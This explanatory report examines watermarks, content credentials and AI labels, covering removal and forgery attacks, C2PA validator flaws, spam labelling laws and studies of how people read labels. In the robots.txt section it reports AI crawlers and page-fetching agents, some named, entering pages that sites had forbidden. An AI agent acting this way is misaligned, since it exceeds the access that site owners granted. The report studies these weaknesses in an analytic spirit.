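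Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that the winning system removed a variety of watermarks while keeping image quality high. Even the team that came fifth out of 65 participants reported, in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), that it had removed the watermark from all 150 of its test images with little loss of quality.

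StegaStamp is an academic watermark from 2020, so we can't infer from this result how SynthID or another commercial system would have done. But SDMI also kept its designs secret, and attackers still broke them. A company that says its watermark is stronger could support that claim by entering the watermark in a contest like this one.

The same kind of watermark that fails against someone who sets out to remove it can survive nearly everything that happens to a picture in normal use. Nemecek and colleagues put Meta's Pixel Seal watermark in 500 AI images, then made compressed, cropped and screenshot-like copies of each. Their software still classified every copy correctly. It counted a watermark as present if at least 192 of its 256 bits (75%) were right. That is 8 standard deviations above the 128 expected by chance, so accidental matches were practically impossible.

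Watermarks in text are more fragile. Young and colleagues, whose report focuses on images, audio and video, say that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing. Zhang and colleagues noted that earlier attempts to remove watermarks this way had mixed success, because the paraphrase often kept some of the original wording or read worse. More specialised attacks work better. United Nations University describes one from 2025 that removes most of the watermark from some schemes without changing the text's meaning. It also quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude's mark may not survive heavy editing, paraphrase or translation.

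### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published unusually specific results when it introduced its text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 English words) and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). Detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where writers have less choice of words. Rijo reported that after a quarter of the words were changed, the detector found the mark in only about 17% of passages.

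Average watermark scores should grow with the square root of a passage's length. By the normal approximation, a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags text that scores more than 2.33 standard deviations above chance. If it detects 80% of 200-token passages, their average score must be about 3.17. Doubling the length to 400 tokens should raise the average score to about 4.48 and the detection rate to 98%. OpenAI's 95% is somewhat lower, probably because some passages offer few choices of words and so gain little from extra length.

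Changing a quarter of the words destroys most of the evidence because each change also affects the evidence from the words that follow. In a scheme like SynthID-Text, the software computes each token's scores from the four tokens before it, so if a quarter of the tokens change at random, only about 24% of five-token runs remain intact (0.75^5). OpenAI's method may use the preceding text differently, but any scheme that depends on preceding text has this weakness to some degree.

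Editing also makes a positive result less trustworthy. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens, and ChatGPT wrote 300 of them with the watermark on. If nobody edits the essays, the detector flags 285 of those 300 and 7 of the 700 human-written ones. If every student who used ChatGPT changes a quarter of the words and the detection rate falls to 17%, the detector flags only 51 of the 300. It still flags the same 7 human-written essays, so about one accusation in eight is wrong instead of one in 42.

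A school could not currently run this check, because OpenAI gives access to its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. In August 2024, OpenAI called evading its earlier, unreleased text watermark "trivial", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024). OpenAI's own tests two years later, with a new method, support that judgment.

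### The value of marks that stop only careless use

Supporters of watermarking generally accept that experts can remove it. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* says a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most AI-generated content from popular models, and that watermarks will probably be of limited use when the stakes are high. Zhang and colleagues also defend weak watermarks, after proving that strong ones are impossible. A weak mark can keep AI text out of training data and make cheating or misinformation harder, though it will not stop a determined attacker.

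Copy protection offers some support for this view. Programmers broke DVD encryption in 1999, and the software for doing so spread worldwide. Yet Biddle and colleagues regarded DVDs as a huge commercial success. They also thought weak protection could be highly effective if people shared files only within small, isolated groups, because a break in one group would not reach the others.

There is also evidence that people who post misleading content do not always remove its marks. A third of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on social networks had a platform's AI label. The people who posted them may not have meant to deceive anyone, so we cannot count these as frauds exposed by a mark, but the labels still gave viewers a warning.

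The reply is convincing for training data and for sorting everyday images, where few people have a reason to interfere. It is weaker for schoolwork, because the students a teacher most wants to identify have a reason to edit. It is weakest for organised fraud and political deception, because people who spend weeks preparing a fake have time to remove a watermark and may need only one unmarked copy.

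### Genuine signatures on malicious software

Removing a mark leaves the reader without information, while forging one gives the reader false information under a trusted name. Software publishers have dealt with forgery for decades, using the same type of certificate as C2PA. A publisher signs a program, and Windows checks the signature to see who made it and whether anyone has altered it since. Certificate authorities are supposed to confirm the publisher's identity before they issue the certificate.

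In January 2001, the certificate authority VeriSign issued two certificates in Microsoft's name to someone who had falsely claimed to work there. VeriSign cancelled them when it discovered the mistake, but the certificates did not include the address of its cancellation list, so Windows could not check it. Microsoft had to distribute a software update so that customers' computers would reject the certificates.

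Other attackers have stolen genuine keys. The people behind Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, signed parts of it with keys from two Taiwanese hardware companies. *Certified Malware* (Doowon Kim, Bum Jun Kwon and Tudor Dumitraș, 2017) examined 325 samples of signed malicious software and found that 189 had valid signatures. Some attackers had used stolen keys, while others had obtained certificates by posing as legitimate companies that did not make software.

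The other 136 samples had malformed signatures. At least 34 antivirus products failed to check signatures properly, so even attackers who could not forge a valid signature could use a malformed one to help malware escape detection.

Cancelling a stolen certificate is also difficult. A time-stamp keeps an honest publisher's signature valid after the certificate expires, as in C2PA, but it also keeps the signature on a malicious program valid if the program was signed before the official cancellation date. The certificate authority can choose an earlier date, but that may invalidate honest software from the same publisher.

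Attackers have also forged website certificates, but browser makers could respond quickly. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. A few companies could protect most of the public because they controlled the software that checked the certificates.

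### Twitter's verification badge

People can sometimes forge a mark without stealing a key. For years, a blue badge on Twitter meant that the company had confirmed the identity of a well-known person or organisation. In November 2022, Twitter began selling the badge for about $8 a month without checking buyers' identities.

Within a day or so, an account with a new badge posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Eli Lilly had to apologise for the message. Twitter suspended sales of the badge, then resumed them a month later, with badges in other colours for companies and governments. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million, partly because it considered the paid badge deceptive.

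Every impostor's badge was genuine in that Twitter had issued it. Twitter had changed the requirements for getting a badge, but many readers still relied on its old meaning. Phone companies have caused similar confusion by vouching for calls whose origin they had not properly checked. Content credentials could do the same if C2PA or a certificate authority admits signers too easily, because readers will see the same symbol beside careful and careless signers.

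### Nikon's cancelled certificates

The first serious test of C2PA's response to a forgery involved Nikon's Z6III camera. Nikon added content credentials to the camera in August 2025, saying it wanted to protect people from falsified and manipulated images. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found he could get the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

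Nikon confirmed the flaw on 4 September and suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon then told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the cameras. Nikon wrote that their existing credentials were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". That included the credentials on genuine photographs. Few people lost anything because the service had run for only a few days, but the same decision after five years could have discredited millions of genuine pictures.

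Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, but common validators still did not check for cancelled certificates by default. When he turned the check on, his forged image failed validation. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic.

The problem remained in 2026. Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the cancellation to November 2025, tested one of Horshack's images in two validators that C2PA had certified as conforming to its standard. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed the user that Nikon had cancelled the certificate. The pug picture was harmless, but a reader who checked a more serious forgery with Adobe's tool could have received the same assurance.

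### Security gaps and C2PA's replies

Golaszewski and colleagues found other problems that would matter to a newspaper or a court. An attacker can replace the trusted time-stamp on a signed picture without invalidating the signature, so a validator may display the wrong date. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location outside the protected part of the file. When the researchers changed the location in one of its pictures, a conforming validator displayed the false one without warning.

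Validators can also reject the credentials of unaltered files. Arizona's Secretary of State signed an image in a trial of C2PA, and validators accepted it in January 2025 but rejected the unchanged file a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that people should not yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. One of them, Neal Krawetz, has designed a competing format for signing media, which gives him an interest in finding flaws in C2PA. But their most important examples use public tools and files, so other researchers can repeat the tests. They also accept that the underlying cryptography is sound, and criticize how C2PA combines its parts.

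C2PA has defended some of these choices on privacy grounds. It made the check for cancelled certificates optional because the one method it permits sends a query about a particular certificate to an online service. That query can reveal something about what the user is viewing. C2PA also allows unprotected fields so that a photographer can delete a location after signing.

Golaszewski and colleagues think C2PA could protect privacy without these weaknesses. A validator could download a complete list of cancelled certificates without revealing which one the user was checking, though C2PA's rules forbid this. An additional signature could record that someone had removed a location while preventing anyone from inserting a false one. Both suggestions seem reasonable, although every validator would have to download the lists and keep them up to date.

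C2PA has also responded by changing the standard, starting with the repairs in version 2.3 in January 2026. Google adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro. Young and colleagues say that C2PA's conformance programme now assigns security levels to signing certificates, so a validator can distinguish a well-protected camera from an ordinary app. These levels apply to the products that sign pictures, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme set no security requirements for the validators that check the pictures. They also found that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

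### When a credential and a watermark disagree

A second mark might expose a misleading credential, but only if someone compares the two. Nemecek and colleagues showed that an AI-generated image can carry both a valid credential describing it only as an edited picture and a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. They did not have to break any encryption, because C2PA does not require signers to state that AI made an image. Software that checks only the credential or only the watermark would not detect the contradiction.

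The researchers signed the images with a certificate they had made themselves, so a validator using C2PA's official list would have reported the credentials as valid but not trusted. To get a trusted credential, an attacker would need approved software that failed to record where the image came from. This makes the attack harder in practice than in the experiment, although the Nikon case shows that approved products can sign things they should not.

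Their proposed remedy is software that would read both marks and report any contradiction. In a test of 3,500 images, including the compressed, cropped and screenshot-like copies, it classified every image correctly. But the test used a single known watermark, and a real validator would need access to many companies' detectors. The method also cannot help if an AI image never had a watermark or somebody has removed it, because nothing would contradict the credential.

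C2PA never promised that signers' statements were true, but that disclaimer matters less to ordinary readers than the symbol they see beside a picture. If platforms show the symbol without checking the picture for a watermark, some readers will take it as evidence that a camera captured the scene.

### Making real pictures look artificial

Forgers can also add AI marks to genuine content. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attacks" for deceptions that make authentic media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear authentic. For example, a government accused of violence would benefit if someone marked a real photograph of that violence as AI-generated. The mark alone would give the government's supporters a reason to dismiss the picture, so the government would not have to persuade the public of another version of events.

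Making a watermark more robust does not solve this problem and can make it worse, as Puccetti warned. A text watermark that survives light editing also survives an edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, so it may attribute to a model something the model never wrote. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which attackers transferred watermarks from open-source tools to other images.

An accurate mark can still cast doubt on a real picture if it is displayed with too little detail. If a newspaper uses AI to repair a scratch in the corner of a photograph, a label reading only "AI used" doesn't distinguish the photograph from an invented scene. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that validators show where the edits occurred and, when possible, include small copies of the earlier images. They also suggest that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leaving weaker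 signals to forensic investigators.

Visible labels are especially easy to fake, since anyone can draw one on a picture. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* warns that a visible mark without a secure credential behind it can confuse people when forged, and may discourage them from consulting better evidence. If someone adds a false AI label to a genuine photograph, the photographer can dispute it with the original file and its camera credential, but few photographers have such a credential.

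## Who stays outside the scheme, and what a missing mark means

Removing a watermark takes at least a little effort, but someone whose software never added one has nothing to remove. Some people stay outside a marking scheme because they have never heard of it or own older equipment, and others because the mark would hurt them. Two older schemes, one for advertising email and one for web crawlers, relied on people in the second group to identify themselves.

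### Labels on unwanted email

In 2000, Colorado passed a law requiring advertisers to label unsolicited commercial email in the subject line. The usual label was "ADV:", which would let people filter advertising or recognise it at a glance. By 2004, 20 states had passed labeling laws. A federal law, the CAN-SPAM Act, then overrode them and required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to plan a national label or explain why it advised against one.

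The FTC's *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005) advised against requiring the labels. In April 2003, when five of the state laws were in force, only 2% of the messages the agency reviewed carried an "ADV" label. That figure doesn't measure compliance, since many of the messages probably had no connection with the five states. The states also struggled to enforce their laws. Only California won a case, with a $2 million penalty. Missouri filed two but could not deliver the court papers to the defendants. Several other states told the FTC that the federal law took effect before they could bring a case.

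South Korea required a Korean equivalent of "ADV" in 2001, and many spammers responded with versions such as "A\*D\*V\*", which a simple filter would miss. In 2002 the legislature banned such alterations, and later that year it required an "@" symbol in the subject line. Korean officials acknowledged that spam had kept increasing under the earlier rules.

The FTC expected law-abiding companies to use a national "ADV" label and spammers to ignore it. If someone received 30 advertisements from law-abiding companies and 70 from spammers, a filter that blocked the label would remove the 30 honest messages and leave all the spam. The FTC warned that people who never saw a labeled message might not know whether a missing label meant that a message was safe. Making it an offence to omit the label would not help investigators either, because spam usually broke several laws already and the hard part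 was finding the sender.

The FTC approved the report by four votes to one, with Commissioner Jon Leibowitz dissenting. He agreed that labels would do little about fraud but thought Congress had wanted them to help people manage advertising from legitimate companies. He noted that those companies had opposed the label because they feared people would not read labeled messages. His argument applies to AI marks too. A mark that only honest companies use can still help people sort those companies' output, provided nobody relies on it to identify dishonest companies.

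Congress did require a label for sexually explicit advertising. From May 2004, senders had to put "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:" in the subject line and keep explicit pictures out of the part of the message people saw first, an arrangement the FTC (2004) compared to a brown paper wrapper. Violators faced fines. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) reports that one large internet provider examined two months of sexually oriented email before filtering and found the label on 25% of it.

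The FTC knew of no reliable statistics on compliance, so this figure is the best available. It suggests a national law with penalties led some senders to label their messages, but most still didn't. Sexually oriented messages fell from 23% of one provider's incoming email in early 2004 to 6% a year later. The FTC thought prosecutions and better filters had probably contributed to the drop.

The agency preferred email authentication to labels. An "ADV" label makes a message easier to throw away, so senders have a reason to omit it. Honest senders do have a reason to adopt authentication, since it helps their mail arrive. An AI mark on a fake photograph works like the "ADV" label, while a camera credential on a real one works more like authentication.

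### Crawlers and robots.txt

Since 1994, websites have used a voluntary signal called robots.txt, a text file that lists which automated programs, or bots, may visit which pages. To keep out GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, a site names it in the file and adds the instruction "Disallow: /". This works only if the bot's operator identifies it truthfully and makes it follow the instruction. Robots.txt became a formal internet standard in 2022, but it has no legal force of its own.

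Search engines had good reason to respect it. They copied a site's pages and sent visitors in return, so both sides benefited from cooperating, and a page its owner wanted to hide was rarely worth a dispute. AI companies have less to lose by ignoring it. A crawler that collects training data sends few visitors back, and an assistant that fetches a page to answer a question may leave the user with no need to visit the page. Sites also can't use the threat of withdrawing their pages as leverage if they have already asked the crawler to stay away.

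Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025) found that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular websites had rules for GPTBot in July 2025.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether bots obey robots.txt. Early in 2025 they placed increasingly strict versions of the file on a busy Duke University website, each for two weeks. One specified a 30-second wait between pages, the next restricted bots to one part of the site, and the last disallowed the whole site. The table shows the average share of bot behaviour that complied.

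| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | Visit one part only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI training-data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average of all nine types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Compliance fell as the instructions became stricter. The 62% figure also overstates the bots' compliance, because many already waited 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to. Headless browsers, which run without a screen and mostly belong to scrapers that don't use a recognised name, almost completely ignored the request to stay out.

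Compliance varied widely among companies that gave their bots recognisable names. GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot all fully obeyed the strictest robots.txt file. Applebot complied only 4% of the time, although Apple promises to respect robots.txt. Some violations may have come from impostors, since a scraper can use another bot's name. The experiment also covered only one site, which exempted eight bots, including Google's main crawler, at the university's request.

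Later figures come mostly from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access and so benefits from evidence of bad behaviour. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% earlier. Digiday reported that the share was 30% by the last quarter, with ChatGPT the worst offender. In the Duke test, OpenAI's page-fetching bot had fully obeyed the request to stay out but mostly ignored the partial restriction.

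TollBit reported that about 15% of identified page-fetching agents on European sites reached forbidden pages in the first half of 2026 (as described in PPC Land, 2026). This figure covers a different region from the earlier 30% figure and excludes training crawlers, so it does not show that compliance has improved.

Bots' work has also changed. Training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by bots that retrieve pages to help answer questions rose by around 33%, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew even faster, rising by 7,851% in a year according to an estimate by the security company HUMAN, cited in Fortune (2026). A training crawler loses little data by skipping one site, but if an assistant skips a page that a user needs, the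 user gets a worse answer and may try a competitor.

Publishers no longer rely on robots.txt alone. TollBit counted 336% more sites blocking or redirecting AI bots than a year earlier. Robots.txt had worked for decades without enforcement, mainly because search engines lost little by obeying it. AI companies that now mark their output voluntarily could also stop if marking became expensive.

### Which image generators add marks

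The most detailed count of image generators that add marks dates from early 2025, before the EU's marking duty applied. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used systems. Most came from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and the rest from popular models and apps on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

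The researchers asked each system for at least two pictures, one of "A PhD student" and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second, they asked for one of a flood in Maastricht instead. They then looked for metadata, content credentials and watermarks, and read each provider's documentation. A system passed if its pictures carried a machine-readable mark or its provider described one. For visible labels, they checked whether the saved picture itself disclosed that AI had made it.

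Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) had a machine-readable mark.

| Kind of system | Number tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own model in their own product | 10 | 8 |
| Products that use another company's model and name it | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Products that don't name the model they use | 15 | 3 |

The study is generous in calling these systems' watermarking "adequate". Five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures, and six relied on ordinary metadata, which a platform can easily remove. But the researchers may have missed watermarks that companies had not disclosed.

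Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems (18%) could put one on the picture, but five of those let users turn it off or removed it for paying customers. The other four (8%) always applied it, and the study's revised abstract uses this lower figure. None of the nine limited the label to deepfakes, because recognising which requests would produce one requires additional software.

The 38% is probably out of date, since the EU duty now applies and more companies have adopted SynthID. Well-known tools had marked nearly all the files in the September 2026 platform audit. But that audit doesn't show how much small apps have improved, because large companies' own products already marked most of their pictures in 2025.

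### Models that anyone can run

Hugging Face's low score reflects a general difficulty with watermarking open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Many of the smaller products used models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Both companies had watermarking software, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find the companies' watermarks in many of the products built on their models.

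The watermark is often separate from the model. Stability AI's and Black Forest Labs' models produce a picture, and an open-source program then adds the mark. A developer can skip that program and get the same picture without the watermark. For text, the software that runs the model adds the watermark, so someone who downloads the model can run it with ordinary random numbers and get text without a watermark.

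Researchers can train an image model so that its weights produce the watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this would make watermarking the default, because developers would have to remove a mark instead of adding one. That could matter a lot for small apps, whose owners mostly accept whatever the model does. An expert could still avoid the mark by retraining a downloaded model or using an older one. A company also can't recall the unmarked models people have already downloaded.

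### Large companies missing from the EU code

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show how they will meet their legal duty to mark AI content. The European Commission's list had 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, of which 103 had signed the section for companies that supply AI systems. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs.

Many other large developers are not on the list, including Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Several of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, so even if they signed, it would have little effect on people who run those models themselves.

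A company that hasn't signed the code may still mark its output. Adobe helped create content credentials and attaches them to its AI images, and ElevenLabs has agreed to use SynthID. The 2025 study also found marks on pictures from Midjourney, Runway, xAI and Stability AI's own website. Companies that haven't signed have the same legal duty in the EU as those that have. The list of signatories is therefore better evidence of who has accepted the code's methods than of whose output carries a mark.

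Nobody knows what share of AI images comes from tools that don't mark their output. But a person who wants an unmarked image needs only one such tool, and could still find one even if nearly every large company joined the scheme.

### The chance that an unmarked image is AI-made

Suppose AI made 300 of 1,000 images and half of those 300 carry a detectable mark. The other 150 AI images have no mark, and neither do the 700 real photographs, so 150 of the 850 unmarked images, or 18%, came from AI. A missing mark therefore lowers the chance that an image came from AI only from 30% to 18%, which is weak evidence that the image is real.

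If coverage rises to 90%, only 30 AI images are unmarked. They are 4% of the 730 images without a mark. In general, if AI makes a share *a* of all images and a share *c* of those carry a detectable mark, the chance that an unmarked image is AI-made is

*a*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ac*).

This assumes that detectors never report a mark on a real photograph. The table shows how the result depends on both shares.

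| Share of images made by AI | 50% coverage | 90% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 54% | 19% | 2% |

As AI images become more common, a larger share of them must be marked to keep the chance that an unmarked image is AI-made from rising. If 90% of AI images are marked, an unmarked image has a 4% chance of being AI-made when 30% of all images are, but a 19% chance when 70% are.

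These figures apply to an image chosen at random, whereas people usually check images that seem suspicious. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 disputed pictures are AI-made, and that the people who posted them mostly chose tools that don't add marks, so only 10% of the 300 carry one. Then 270 of the 970 unmarked pictures are AI-made. A missing mark therefore lowers the chance that a disputed picture is AI-made only from 30% to 28%, even if 90% of all AI images carry a mark.

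Readers who learn from experience that unmarked pictures are almost always real may assume that a disputed unmarked picture is real too. A successful marking scheme can therefore make the remaining unmarked fakes more convincing, as the FTC feared would happen with unlabeled spam. Experiments are needed to test whether people reason this way.

### The chance that a reported mark is real

A detected mark is much stronger evidence than a missing one, but its strength depends on how common marked content is. Suppose a text detector finds 80% of marked passages and has a false positive rate of 1%, about what OpenAI reported for passages of roughly 150 words. If 5% of 10,000 texts are marked, it finds 400 of the 500 marked texts and wrongly flags 95 of the other 9,500, so about 81% of the texts it flags are marked.

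If only 1% of the texts are marked, the detector finds 80 of the 100 marked texts and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 unmarked ones, so only 45% of the texts it flags are marked. A magazine editor whose contributors rarely use AI would be in this position, even with the same detector that works well for a teacher whose students use AI often.

The operator can require stronger evidence before flagging a text. By the normal approximation, lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the detection rate for these short passages from 80% to about 53%. If 100 of 10,000 texts were marked, the detector would find about 53 of them, miss the other 47, and wrongly flag about 10 unmarked texts. About 84% of the flagged texts would therefore be marked.

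A missing alarm is far less useful for text than for images, because so many sources add no mark. Suppose AI wrote 3,000 of the 10,000 texts but only 500 of them are marked. The original detector, with its 1% false positive rate, raises no alarm for 9,505 texts, and AI wrote about 2,575 of those, or 27%. The share was 30% before the test, so a teacher who treats the result as proof that a student wrote the work is relying on almost no evidence.

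### Real photographs without credentials

Camera credentials have the opposite effect on pictures that lack them. If only 5% of the 700 real photographs in the earlier example have one, a picture without one has a 69% chance of being real, down from 70% before anyone checked. At present, a missing credential should hardly affect anyone's judgment.

That would change if camera credentials became common. If 90% of real photographs had them, only 70 real pictures would lack one, alongside the 300 AI images, and a picture without a credential would have a 19% chance of being real. Wider adoption would therefore bring much more suspicion on an honest photographer with an old phone, who had done nothing differently.

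If AI images and real photographs are marked at the same rate, the absence of a mark is no evidence of whether an image is AI-made. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images are AI-made and the rest are real photographs. If 90% of the AI images carry an AI mark and 90% of the photographs carry a camera credential, 30 AI images and 70 photographs would have neither. An unmarked image would then have a 30% chance of being AI-made, the same as before the check, although readers would know much more about the other 900 images.

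Those 100 would probably include many pictures that matter. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, point out that the absence of C2PA metadata can lower trust in a picture, and that some people who create or own media don't want to be identified. C2PA's specifications call for participation to be optional for creators, but Kaye and Dixon warn that products could override some of the privacy protections. C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and the suppression of speech.

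A witness who films police violence may have good reason to turn off anything that records the time, place or device. If editors and platforms treat missing credentials as a sign of fakery, a witness who takes this precaution risks not being believed.

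## Who can read a mark, and what they do with it

Even when a mark reaches the reader's screen, the reader still has to notice and understand it. Browser makers have studied this problem more closely than anyone else, because for years they displayed signs of a website's identity next to its address.

### Padlocks and company names

A padlock in the address bar meant that the site used HTTPS. To get a basic certificate for HTTPS, the site's owner only had to prove control of the domain name. An Extended Validation (EV) certificate cost more and took days or weeks to obtain, because a certificate authority also confirmed which legal entity owned the site. Browsers displayed that entity's name beside the address, so a customer who expected to see "PayPal, Inc." could, in theory, notice that it was missing from a fraudulent copy.

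Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested whether people noticed the company name on EV pages. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the name from a random 1% of people using the standard version of Chrome and compared them with another 1% who could still see it. Each group contained millions of browsers. If people relied on the name, they should have hesitated to enter a password or card number without it, but the two groups behaved almost identically. In both, the rate of form submissions on EV pages was 43.5%, and people accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a card number about 56% of the time.

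People who could see the name clicked on that part of the address bar more often, but they rarely did anything in the panel that opened. Of the 20 most popular EV sites, only one had a clear drop in visits from people who couldn't see the name. The experiment used genuine sites that looked normal, so it doesn't show whether a missing name would help someone who was already suspicious, though a careful forger tries not to arouse suspicion.

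The same researchers surveyed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain about a weakness in EV certificates. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll legally registered a second Stripe, Inc., in a different state from the payments firm, and obtained an EV certificate in that name. People could tell the two companies apart only by jurisdiction. The researchers showed participants a PayPal or HSBC login page, sometimes with the wrong country code beside the company's name. How comfortable participants felt about logging in did not differ significantly between versions. At most 8% in any group mentioned that the code looked odd, and one who noticed a Mexican code on PayPal's page said it still seemed legitimate.

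People noticed the padlock but read too much into it. Many participants gave it as their reason for feeling safe, although a fraudster who registers a lookalike domain can get one too. In June 2019 the FBI warned people not to trust a website just because it had a padlock. According to TechSpot, only 11% of people surveyed in 2021 knew what the padlock meant.

Browser makers eventually dropped both signs. Apple removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox followed in 2019. In May 2023, the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* announced that Chrome would replace its padlock with a neutral icon, which it did that September. The Chrome security team, quoted by Zeus News, said the lock misled people about whether a page was trustworthy.

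Because HTTPS had become normal, Chrome could drop the padlock and instead warn users about sites without HTTPS. Thompson and colleagues illustrated this choice in their slides with two dashboard lights, "check engine" and "engine OK". The pin that some platforms put on pictures with content credentials is an "engine OK" light, and most genuine photographs don't have it. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, fears that such marks will give people false confidence in the content that carries them, as the padlock did.

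### Marks that software reads

The certificates behind the padlock worked well even though people misunderstood the padlock. When a certificate is invalid, the browser stops and shows a full-page warning, and the visitor doesn't have to know what a certificate is. Mail servers likewise check a message's authentication and can send the message to the spam folder if it fails, before the recipient sees it. Thompson and colleagues recommended warnings that interrupt people over signs of approval that people have to look for.

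Software can act on AI marks automatically for some purposes, such as leaving marked text out of a company's training data or sending marked videos of politicians to a moderator. A mail server can reject messages that fail authentication because a bank's genuine mail should pass. But a platform that rejected every marked picture would remove birthday cards along with frauds, because the mark records how someone made the picture, not whether the claim beside it is true. Platforms therefore usually label marked content and let readers judge it.

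### What an AI label changes

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested an AI label on 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing it to ChatGPT. These readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the others did, and were less interested in learning more about the policy. The label did not significantly change their support for the policy or their general worry about misinformation.

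The effect was small, and the sample represents the British public well. It was smaller still among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. About half of those asked had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the reaction may have weakened since as AI text has become familiar.

A label that makes people doubt everything it appears on is useful only if most of those things are false. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, examined this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each participant judged 24 social media posts, half of them true. Half of the true posts and half of the false ones had AI-generated images, and the rest had human-made ones. One group saw no labels, one saw accurate labels, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

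The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not.

| Post | Effect of labels on correct judgments |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More correct |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer correct |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer correct |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

People correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9% of the time) than when it did not (82.1%). But the labels also made people doubt true claims with AI illustrations and believe more false claims with ordinary photographs. People had treated "AI-generated" as a judgment of the claim. Their overall ability to tell true from false fell from 0.47 to 0.41, on a scale where zero means guessing. For someone with no general tendency to believe or disbelieve, that is roughly the difference between 59% and 58% correct answers.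 The drop was barely statistically significant, but the labels did not make people better judges overall.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a label affects anything beyond the item that carries it. Wang and colleagues showed each person a single article and asked about misinformation in general, so their readers had no unlabeled article to compare it with. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mixed labeled and unlabeled posts, as a real feed does, so people could draw conclusions from a missing label.

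Older research supports the same conclusion. Psychologists found several years ago that putting fact-checkers' warnings on some headlines made the others more believable, which they called the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this effect persisted even when researchers explained the labeling policy to participants. It also describes an experiment in which people read identical Airbnb host profiles. Attributing a profile to AI reduced trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human writing. Social networks label some AI content and miss the rest, so experiments with mixed content are a better guide to how labels work there.

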